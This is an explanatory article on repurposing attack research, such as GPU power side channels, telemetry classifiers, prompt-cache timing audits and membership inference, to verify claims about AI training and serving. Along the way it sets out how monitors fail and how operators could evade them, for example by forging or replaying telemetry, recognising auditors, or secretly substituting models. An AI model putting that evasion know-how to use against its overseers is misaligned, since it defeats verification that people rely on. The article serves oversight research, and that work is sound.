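# Repurposing offensive security research as an instrument of AI oversight

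## What attackers and overseers both want to know

Attack research is published work that shows how an outsider could get protected information from a system or make it behave in ways its owner meant to prevent. In artificial intelligence (AI), it covers the chips that run AI models and the models themselves, which companies often offer over the internet while keeping their inner workings secret. Security researchers have shown that a chip's power use reveals something about the work it is doing, and that a model's outputs reveal something about how it was built. Regulators, independent auditors and people who design arms-control agreements have since taken an interest in the same techniques. They want to check what companies and governments claim about their AI, and techniques that work without the owner's help are useful when they cannot rely on the owner's word.

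The operator is the party that runs the chips or serves the model, and the verifier is the party that checks the operator's claims. An attacker is in roughly the same position as the verifier, observing the operator from outside, so the two ask many of the same questions.

### Threat models

To judge a security result, readers need to know what the attacker could already do. Papers in the field therefore state a threat model: who the attacker is, what access it has and what it wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive AI systems by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt a service, make a model produce wrong outputs, or learn private information. The last goal includes model extraction, the recovery of information about a model such as its weights or architecture. Access ranges from control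 over the training data to query access, which allows only sending inputs and reading outputs. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the weights.

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who rents part of a chip in a cloud data centre while a stranger runs a model on another part. The attacker wants to learn the architecture of the stranger's model, such as its number of layers. The cloud provider has isolated the two customers' memory and processing, but the attacker can still read the chip's power use and temperature, because the sensors measure the physical chip and can't be divided between tenants. Under those conditions, the researchers identified the model's family with an average accuracy above 89%, choosing among publicly available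 models. The attack as described doesn't work without the power and temperature readings, and every result of this kind similarly depends on what the attacker can access.

Verification papers also have threat models, but in these the observer is honest and the observed party may cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, assumes a verifier who owns a current probe on the chip's power supply, and an operator who controls all the software on the chip but cannot touch the probe. Unlike the neighbour in *Energon*, an operator under inspection knows it is being watched and may have prepared, which makes the task much harder. Kimpson tested several ways of disguising work, but did not test an operator who tunes the disguise to evade the particular detector in use.

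### Training and inference

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple arithmetic operations at once. A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training finds good weights by repeating the same step many times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model to produce predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error in those predictions. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights.

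Inference is the use of a trained model. It needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. For a language model, it has two parts, which Kimpson recorded separately: reading the user's prompt (prefill) and generating the reply piece by piece (decode). Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples, counts as training because it includes the backward pass and the weight update. Inference has neither, so an observer might be able to distinguish it from training through a physical side channel, such as the current a chip draws.

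### From vector to token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, describe the last stage of a typical model. After processing the text so far, the network holds a vector *h*, a list of a few thousand numbers. It multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* that has one row for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. The result is one score per token, the logits:

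ℓ = *Wh*

The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at *T* = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature raises the first to 87%. Logprobs are the natural logarithms of the probabilities at *T* = 1, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Because *h* has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, the logits also follow a mathematical pattern that differs from model to model.

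A customer sees very little of this. Companies sell access through an application programming interface (API), an address to which a customer's program sends a prompt and from which it receives text. An endpoint is one model served by one provider at one such address. Some endpoints also return logprobs for the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs on request. Logprobs are far more useful to an auditor than the text, because they show part of the distribution from which each token is a single draw.

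The values also often differ slightly between two runs of the same prompt on the same model, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests and may route it to different hardware. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a difference alone that someone changed the model.

### The shared questions

An overseer may need to know whether a chip is being used for training or inference. Some proposed agreements would restrict training above a certain scale but leave inference alone, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that enforcing such a rule requires distinguishing the two on the monitored hardware. The cloud tenant in *Energon* wants to know what its neighbour's chip is running in order to copy or attack the model. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes another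 attack with that aim, in which one tenant identifies a neighbour's language model from traffic on a link they share. These attackers want to know which model is running, while the verifier may need only the type of workload.

*How much computing was done?* Governments have used the size of a training run as a rough marker of how capable and risky the resulting model may be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of the former US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If 10,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach that figure in 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months. Attackers' interest in the quantity of work goes back at least to *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018), which describes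 an attacker who rents space in a data centre, infers the other tenants' power use from small changes in the shared voltage, and uses that knowledge to time a deliberate overload. Power is only a proxy for operations, and converting one into the other requires assumptions about the chips.

Attackers and paying customers both want to know which model is answering them. Many applications don't name the language model they are built on, and some weaknesses belong to particular models, so an attacker who can identify the model can choose an attack to fit. The method in *LLMmap* (2024) usually needed only three to eight queries to identify the right version from 42 common ones, with accuracy above 95%. Customers often buy access through gateways that resell many companies' models, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how a gateway can answer with a different model from the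 one requested. The paper calls this substitution when another model replaces the requested one entirely and dilution when it handles only a fraction of the traffic. Either can result from misconfiguration or dishonesty.

Attackers and overseers both want to know whether a model has changed. An attack that works on one version may fail on the next, so attackers have reason to track versions. Among overseers, Chauvin and colleagues mention developers whose products depend on stable behaviour, researchers who need to reproduce results, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the company keeps serving it. That assumption can fail even if the weights stay the same. In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on X had three incidents involving modified system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. Grok's developer attributed two to rogue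 employees and one to a bad update.

### Scoring a detector

None of these questions can be answered with certainty. A detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the last question as a statistical test between the hypotheses that the model is the same and that it has changed. Such a test can report a change that did not happen, which is a false positive, or miss one that did, which is a false negative.

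Suppose a verifier tests a detector on ten short recordings from a chip, two made during training and eight during inference. The training recordings score 0.9 and 0.6. The inference recordings score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Alarm when the score exceeds | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
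| 0.80 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| No alarm at any score | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The detection rate is the share of training that raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent work that does. Accuracy is the share of all recordings that the detector classifies correctly. It is the easiest of these figures to misread. The first two settings have the same accuracy, although one catches all the training and the other only half, and a detector that never raises an alarm is still 80% accurate because 80% of the recordings are innocent. For this reason, Gargiulo and Kulp also report a score that gives each class equal weight however many recordings it has. Their detector told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy and scored 0.955 out of 1 on this second measure.

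The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen training recording scores higher than a randomly chosen inference recording. It does not depend on where the verifier sets the threshold. In the example, the training recording scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Chauvin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.915 for their test of whether a model has changed, averaged over many small modifications to five models. An AUC helps in comparing methods, but a verifier who has to act must choose a threshold, which determines the two error rates.

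In *API-TAIL* (2026), auditors looked for endpoints that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069 on 26 honest endpoints, and the detection rate (statistical power) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings. Whether these rates are good enough depends on what follows an alarm. A customer might just repeat the audit, but a public accusation calls for much stronger evidence.

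False alarms matter more when monitoring is continuous. An hour contains 720 five-second recordings, so the 12.5% false-alarm rate in the table would mean 90 false alarms an hour on a chip that does no training. Kimpson's monitor therefore waits until three of five consecutive recordings look suspicious, and he counts false alarms over time as well as per recording. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Waiting for repetition helps against random flukes but does little against innocent work that always looks like training. In simulations of a data centre's power draw, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that five loads involving no training all scored as training, including an inference service whose requests arrived in regular pulses.

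### Declared and undeclared computing

A measurement can only confirm or contradict a claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, starts with declarations. The operator, which the paper calls the Prover, reports the computing clusters it owns and what it uses them for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then has two jobs, each with two parts.

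The verifier's first job is to establish that the operator did the computing it declared and that this work complies with the rules. An operator might lie about how it trained a model, or it might describe the training truthfully and hope nobody notices that it used prohibited data. The second job is to establish that the operator did no undeclared computing, either inside a known data centre or in a cluster it never reported. An operator that passes both checks is compliant as a whole. Baker and colleagues restrict the checks to large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months.

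This division shows how much any one technique leaves open. Kimpson's probe is meant to detect undeclared work on a chip the verifier already knows about, so it cannot help with a building nobody has found. An API audit applies to declared inference and checks whether an endpoint serves the model its operator names. Baker and colleagues warn against relying on such audits alone, because public products reveal nothing about private deployments, a dishonest operator might recognise the test and answer it differently, and a model's behaviour does not reveal its training history. Their framework is also only about as strong as its weakest part, because an operator with something to hide will choose the route least likely to be detected.

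### Who the overseers are

Some overseers already have legal powers. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office began by requesting information from model providers, and sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

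Academic auditors have no such powers and work with the access any customer can buy. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Customers can run the cheaper tests themselves. One *API-TAIL* audit takes 200 requests, a few minutes of computing and less than 16 US cents in API charges.

No inspectors yet check AI data centres under an international agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think unilateral methods such as satellite images and intelligence work are of limited use because these do not reliably show what a rival's computers are calculating. They are more hopeful about cooperative verification, in which the inspected state lets the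 other side examine its hardware and attach monitoring equipment, though much of that equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that technical checks on and around the chips will remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress, and suggest that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance sooner.

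## When an attack becomes an oversight tool

Researchers were turning attacks into monitoring tools well before anyone proposed doing so for AI. In *Potentia est Scientia* (2012), Clark, Ransford and Fu measured the current that computers drew from a wall socket and used it both to spy on browsing and to detect malware. From the current alone, their software identified which of 50 popular web pages a laptop was loading. On average, 87% of its identifications were correct, and it caught 74% of the page loads. They then deliberately infected a Windows-based oscilloscope with malware and saw its current jump once a second when it was supposed to be idle.

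Repurposing an attack means using its inference, from an observable signal to a hidden fact, to check whether a party is doing what it claims or what a rule requires. A verifier makes the same inference an intruder would, but to test a claim rather than to gain an advantage. The verifier also has some right to take the measurement, under a law, a treaty, a contract or just an ordinary customer account, which can make the work easier. Clark and colleagues doubted that an eavesdropper could often tamper with a victim's power outlet unnoticed, but a hospital can fit a meter to its own equipment whenever it likes. A verifier does need stronger evidence than an eavesdropper, who can act on a good guess, because the verifier has to convince someone else.

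Several related activities use the same techniques. In red teaming, people attack a system, usually at its owner's invitation, to find weaknesses the owner can fix. A verifier may learn that the operator broke a rule without finding any weakness. In an ordinary audit, the operator opens its records or systems to the auditor, who has less need for side channels as a result. Espionage is closer to verification, since a spy may also want to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement. But spies work in secret and usually can't publish their evidence without exposing how they got it.

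Three questions help with borderline cases: whose secret does the measurement expose, who consented to it, and who can check the result?

### Precedents outside AI

In *WattsUpDoc* (2013), Clark, Ransford and colleagues developed the oscilloscope experiment into a malware detector for machines whose manufacturers discourage owners from installing antivirus software. They tested it on a pharmaceutical compounder, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, and on an industrial control computer. The detector was at least 94% accurate on malware it had trained on. For unfamiliar malware, accuracy fell to 84.2% on the compounder and 91.3% on the control computer.

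The US military's research agency, DARPA, later funded work on the same idea through its *LADS* programme. The programme, which met prospective applicants in October 2015 and has since ended, sought separate monitors that could use a small device's radio emissions, sound, power use or heat to confirm what software the device was running.

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to GPUs. Criminals sometimes break into other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, and mining gives the magnetic field around a GPU a distinctive rhythm. With a magnetic sensor costing about $3, the researchers detected over 98% of mining on 14 GPU models, with a false alarm rate below 0.7%. When they trained the detector on one model and tested it on the other 13, it caught 83.3% of mining on average and 49% on the worst model. Another group had already used GPU magnetic signals to work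 out the structure of neural networks, and Communications of the ACM reports that the two groups used identical sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite both *LADS* and *MagTracer* as forerunners of their probe on a GPU's power supply.

### Why verifiers need more than attackers

The owners of these machines had good reason to want the monitoring, since it was meant to catch an intruder's software, but an AI verifier may have to catch the owner. *WattsUpDoc* could exclude malware written specifically to evade power analysis because attackers that determined seemed to be rare. A treaty verifier can't make the same exclusion, because an operator determined to evade monitoring is the main reason for having a verifier.

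*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes what this means for measurements on chips. Earlier researchers mostly ran known workloads under cooperative conditions and recorded the power each one drew. A verifier has to infer the workload from the power, while an operator who controls the workload tries to mislead the verifier.

Even without evasion, a technique that is good enough for an attacker can be useless to a verifier. Suppose a technique works on one target in twenty. An attacker who tries it on 60 unrelated targets has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), and one may be enough. A verifier who tries it on 60 operators, all of them cheating, should expect to catch three. False alarms also harm the verifier more, since an attacker who follows a false lead loses only a little time. The success rate in an attack paper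 is therefore a poor guide to the technique's usefulness to a verifier.

But a verifier has some advantages. It may be able to choose the system's inputs, repeat the measurement as often as it likes, and observe innocent behaviour directly. All three helped in an audit of commercial language models.

### The prompt-cache audit

Before a language model starts to answer, it computes intermediate results for every token of the prompt. Many prompts open with the same long instructions, so some providers store these results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. This is called prompt caching, and it usually makes the answer start sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast reply may reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Security researchers had studied this leak mainly in simulations before Gu, Li and colleagues used it to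 test real services in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025).

The researchers used their own accounts to play both victim and attacker. Their prompts were random letters, which no real customer was likely to have sent. In one condition, the victim's account sent a prompt and the attacker's account then sent one with the same opening. In the other, the researchers sent a prompt that matched nothing in the cache. They collected 250 response times in each condition and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of replies arrived within half a second in the first condition but only 20% did in the second, the gap at that point would be 50 percentage points. The researchers reported caching only when a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They tested a single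 user in both roles, then two users in one organisation, and finally users in different organisations, which showed how widely customers shared each cache.

The attacker and the auditor both infer from a fast reply that a prompt is already in the cache. An attacker assumes that customers share the cache and uses fast replies to try to learn what a stranger wrote. An auditor, who already knows the earlier prompt, uses them to test whether customers share the cache, which turned out to be much easier. One wrong token ruins the attacker's match, and each guess enters the cache, which spoils any repeat measurement. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct other people's prompts in practice, but as auditors they could generate new random prompts without limit, and testing a chat model cost them less than $9.

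The researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at eight. At seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model had a cache that all customers shared. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organisation. The results for Anthropic and for OpenAI's chat model matched the companies' documentation, which is some evidence that the test works. They reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them 60 days before publication. At least five providers then made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

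The test did not clear the other nine providers, because its low false-alarm rate makes only positive results convincing. It found no timing difference for DeepSeek, one of the nine, even though DeepSeek openly used a cache and reported in its replies how many tokens had come from it.

A positive or negative result also holds only for the route that the auditor tested. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the test in late 2025 on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three kept different customers' caches separate when he used them directly, but the sharing reappeared when he went through the OpenRouter gateway. OpenRouter sent its customers' requests under its own account, so the providers treated them all as one customer. Groq's usage reports showed cached tokens in every test across accounts, and OpenAI's showed them in 4.8% of tests. Customers who supplied their own provider credentials to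 OpenRouter avoided the problem. Fahey credits the earlier study by Gu and colleagues with showing that an attacker could recover prompts token by token, but Gu and colleagues say they could not do this.

The three questions have fairly reassuring answers here. The researchers exposed how the providers handled prompts without exposing any stranger's prompt. The providers had not consented, but they were warned before publication. The researchers released their code and data, so others could check the work. A provider that knew about the test would gain little by evading it, because removing the timing difference for everyone would also close the leak. To cheat, it would have to recognise the auditors and treat them differently.

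But the audit also revealed the architecture of an OpenAI embedding model, which OpenAI had not published and customers had no need to know. Embedding models convert text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. This one reused stored results for prompts with the same opening and different endings, which is possible only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones. Gu and colleagues concluded that it was a decoder-only transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models. They acknowledge that such a finding may leak a company's intellectual property, so a verifier with a legitimate question can also learn an unrelated trade secret.

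### Membership inference as an audit

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues presented it as an attack on privacy. They trained a second model to distinguish the target model's predictions on its training data from its predictions on new data. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so learning that someone was in the data would reveal that they had been a patient.

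The technique has since become an audit in two ways, which *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes. In the first, a developer attacks its own model before release to see how much the model would reveal about the people in its training data. The developer has consented and can check every answer against the training set, so this is red teaming. In the second, an outsider makes a claim about someone else's model, and the owner may dispute it.

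In a copyright claim, the claimant already has the text, but the developer's training data is secret. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) applied a membership test to 34 legally obtained O'Reilly Media books to see whether OpenAI's models recognised paywalled passages. GPT-4o did, with a book-level AUC of 0.82, while GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. The sample was small and the margins of error were wide.

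*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests like this can't prove that a model was trained on a particular text, however well they score. To convince a judge, the claimant has to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the text. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without that text in its training data. Gu and colleagues could make the equivalent comparison at any time by sending an uncached prompt. A copyright claimant would have to retrain another company's model on data that the company keeps secret. Many researchers instead compare the disputed text with newer text that the model can't have seen, but newer text also covers newer events, and the test may be detecting that difference.

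Claimants who plan ahead can get around the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a news publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article. The claimant later ranks all the possible numbers by how likely the model finds them. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to come near the top, so

false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

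where *N* is the count of possible numbers and *k* is the lowest rank that the claimant will accept as proof. With a billion possible numbers, a real one among the top thousand would occur by chance at most once in a million cases. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks placed in the text before publication, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. None of this helps an author whose unmarked book is already online, unless the model recites it.

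Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built the missing comparison for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar difficulty from the same kind of source, randomly chose one of each pair to include, and reran a late stage of the model's training. The developer's original run served as the version without those documents. Even with this ideal comparison, a test with a 1% false-positive rate caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once. If a tenth of a claimant's documents had been in the training data, about 70% of the resulting accusations would be false. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised the detection rate to 31.4%. Without a comparison model, which outsiders usually lack for closed systems, the tests did little better than guessing.

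Training on a collection of documents is easier to detect than training on a single document. With the ideal comparison and 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents, at a 5% false-positive rate. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a better position than someone who wrote one essay, provided it can find similar text that the developer did not use and a comparison model close to the one in dispute.

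*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) warns that a high membership inference score can come from near-copies of a text, so it doesn't prove that the developer used a particular record. Developers can also make detection harder by rewording the training text. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that this substantially weakened the tests, even though the text kept its meaning. They also note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

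Membership inference is more useful earlier in a dispute. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that even an incomplete list of likely training documents can give investigators concrete leads, which someone with access to the developer's records could then check.

### Competitors as auditors

Suppose a company queries a rival's model until it has worked out part of the design, and calls this an audit. The design is the rival's secret, the rival never agreed to the test, and nobody can check the results if the company keeps them private. Similarly, Fahey writes that a competitor could probe a shared prompt cache to find out whether another organisation uses particular prompts or workflows, which he calls corporate espionage. He took the same measurement, but looked only for prompts he had planted.

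To judge whether an attack serves oversight, readers can ask which claim or rule the company was testing, whether it collected more than the test needed, and whether it published enough for others to repeat the work. The answers are more informative than a stated purpose, which can't settle the question because anyone can state one. These questions are harder to answer for model extraction, since researchers have published the same finding both as an attack and as a way of holding providers to account.

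A commercial interest doesn't disqualify an auditor either. Percy Liang, one of the researchers behind the 2025 cache audit, co-founded Together AI, which was one of the 17 providers tested and sold the same Llama model as several of the others. The audit found no caching at Together, but it found that four of the others selling that model shared caches between customers. The paper declares the interest and states that every provider was tested the same way and that Together saw no results before publication. A rival that doubted the audit could examine the released data or run the test itself, although providers that have since stopped sharing their caches should now pass.

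## Side channels: telling what kind of work a chip is doing

The prompt-cache audit needed only ordinary customer accounts, but a customer can't see whether the operator is also training a model that it doesn't offer to anyone. A verifier has to measure the chips to find out. Attack research provides a way to do this. A GPU draws more current for some operations than for others, so changes in the current reveal a good deal about the work it is doing.

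### From copying a network to checking a claim

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) set out to copy a neural network's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions. They placed a $3 sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable, where the magnetic field rises and falls with the current. The GPU runs the network as a sequence of steps and has to finish each one before starting the next. The current drops sharply between steps, so a recording shows where each step begins and ends. The signal depends on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the particular numbers in the calculation.

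The attacker in this study could give the network a batch of inputs of known size but could not run any code on the machine. The attacker also needed a similar GPU, which the researchers used to record 500 networks of known design. They trained a classifier on these recordings to label each moment with the step in progress. They then estimated the dimensions of every layer and adjusted the estimates until each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. The classifier labelled 96.8% of moments correctly, and the researchers recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks.

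The method also worked on a second GPU of the same model, but it did poorly when the researchers trained it on newer GPUs and tested it on an older one. They kept the software versions the same because an upgrade can alter the signal. A verifier that learns to recognise training workloads on its own hardware has the same difficulty when it moves to the operator's hardware.

Later attacks recovered more, or worked from further away. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extracted weights from a small two-layer network while it ran on a GPU's tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. They measured the chip's emissions with a probe held directly over it. For each possible value of a weight, they predicted how the emissions should vary with the input, then looked for the value whose prediction best matched the measurements. They also picked up emissions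 from a GPU a metre away, through glass, though they describe their long-distance work on language models as exploratory. Xiao, Feng and colleagues describe ModelSpy (2026), an attack that recovers a network's complete architecture from several metres away, even through walls.

A verifier who only wants to know whether a chip is training needs much less than this. Baker and colleagues propose attaching sensors to AI chips and comparing the readings with the operator's declarations, for example by checking whether the pattern of power use fits the reported work. Because the sensors are separate devices, the verifier doesn't have to trust security features built into the chips. But an operator who has read the attack papers may reasonably ask what else the sensors could record.

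### Why training shows up in the current

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari argue that training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A high power reading alone doesn't identify training, because the verifier doesn't know how much text the chip has processed. Rahman and Tajdari also ran 286 configurations without any training on an H100, a data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA, and measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a detector has to look at how the readings change over time.

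The most recognisable change comes with the optimizer update. During the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During the update, it has to fetch each weight it is training, make a small correction and write the result back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the speed of the memory to limit this phase, so that the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting and the current falls. They measure the depth of the dip as

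depth = 1 − (lowest average current over 20 milliseconds) / (median current)

If the current is normally 100 units and falls to 32 during the update, the depth is 0.68. The current is fairly even during the forward and backward passes, so their depth is near zero. Inference has no update, but a chip that pauses between jobs also produces a dip. The two dips differ in frequency, since an idle chip gives off mostly high-frequency noise while the signal during an update is mostly below 10 kHz. In all the AI work Gargiulo and Kulp recorded, almost all of the signal was below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

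Training on many GPUs has another rhythm, because the chips calculate separately, then exchange results, and all have to wait for the slowest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a model of data-centre power, based on published measurements, in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by around 30% during the exchange. A single GPU doesn't have to wait for others, and on one A100, an older data-centre chip, the training rhythm changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. A verifier measuring one chip would therefore look for a different signal than one measuring a whole building.

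### Who controls the sensor

NVIDIA's management software already provides readings from a GPU once a second, including its power, temperature, memory use and traffic with the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the newest data-centre models. They trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else, and it was 98.2% accurate. When they left one type of GPU out of the classifier's training data, it still labelled at least 99% of that GPU's recordings correctly. Collecting the readings doesn't noticeably slow the chip, and the readings contain no weights or training data.

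About 3% of the recordings that contained no training raised a false alarm. Each recording lasted 30 seconds, so a chip doing only permitted work might cause about four false alarms an hour. These would probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some operators would face more of them than others.

The larger difficulty is that the operator's software delivers the readings. An operator could invent them, or replay readings from an earlier period of permitted work while the chip trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari state that their result holds only if the operator cannot do this. They call for a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a cryptographic signature on the data, and proof that nobody has modified the monitoring program. Gargiulo and Kulp also raise the problem of replayed telemetry, and note that no improvement to the classifier can fix it.

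Telemetry is more reliable when a cloud company checks its own customers, because a customer controls the job but not the underlying machine. The customer can change what the chip does but can't falsify its readings. The 98.2% figure is therefore most useful today to a cloud provider, and much less useful to a treaty inspector who has to rely on a foreign government's computers.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that neither the computer nor the GPU can be trusted. Their verifier sends the chip a task and measures how long the answer takes, which should be longer if the chip is also doing other work. The tasks include puzzles that require many guesses in parallel, long chains of calculations that must be done in a fixed order, and large matrix multiplications that use the same tensor cores as AI models. In each case,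 the answer took longer when a language model was running on the chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

In another of their tests, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory, most of what the chip has, with random data. Later, at a moment the operator can't predict, it asks for a calculation that needs those data. If the operator has moved them elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip must fetch them over a slower connection. This added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time, which made it easy to tell whether the data had been moved. A model with 72 billion parameters was large enough to push some of the data out and cause a delay.

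These tests show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not that it is training. The competing workloads in the experiments were language models doing inference. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false or missed alarms. Running the puzzles continuously also uses power and slows down permitted work. The memory test uses little power but takes up space that an operator would want for its own models, so it seems better suited to a chip that is supposed to be idle than to one serving millions of users.

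A probe owned by the verifier has fewer of these problems. It clamps around the GPU's power cable and records the current directly, so the operator can only change the reading by changing the work itself. The verifier gets one signal instead of nine, but can take millions of readings a second instead of one.

| Method | Who controls the measurement | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
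| On-chip telemetry | The operator's software delivers the readings | Whether the chip is training | The operator could forge or replay the readings |
| Timed challenges | The verifier sets the task and times the answer, but the operator's chip does the work | Whether the chip is busy or its memory is full | They don't identify training, and their error rates are unknown |
| External current probe | The verifier | The type of work, or a departure from declared work | The verifier needs physical access and has to protect the probe |

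The methods can also be used to check one another. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer while a smart plug measured its power at the wall. During ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the plug. During some evasion attempts, the plug also picked up heavy CPU activity that the GPU's own readings could not show. An operator who forged telemetry would have to keep it consistent with any external meter.

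### Seventeen models on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the external probe on a single NVIDIA H200, making 930 five-second recordings at about ten million readings a second. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The kinds of training were adjusting all the model's weights, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and processing several batches of examples before each update. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying data and generating random numbers, with an idle chip as a baseline. They recorded each workload ten times.

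The detector first reduces each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal is spread across frequencies. None depends on the signal's overall strength, and the probe records only changes in the current, so the detector can't identify AI work just from high power use. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classifies the work as AI or non-AI. If it is AI, a second random forest classifies it as training or inference.

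To find out whether the detector had learned something general, the researchers tested it on models it had never encountered. Its 97% accuracy comes from this test, and compares with 55% for a detector that always answered "training". Its score of 0.955 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. For each class,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

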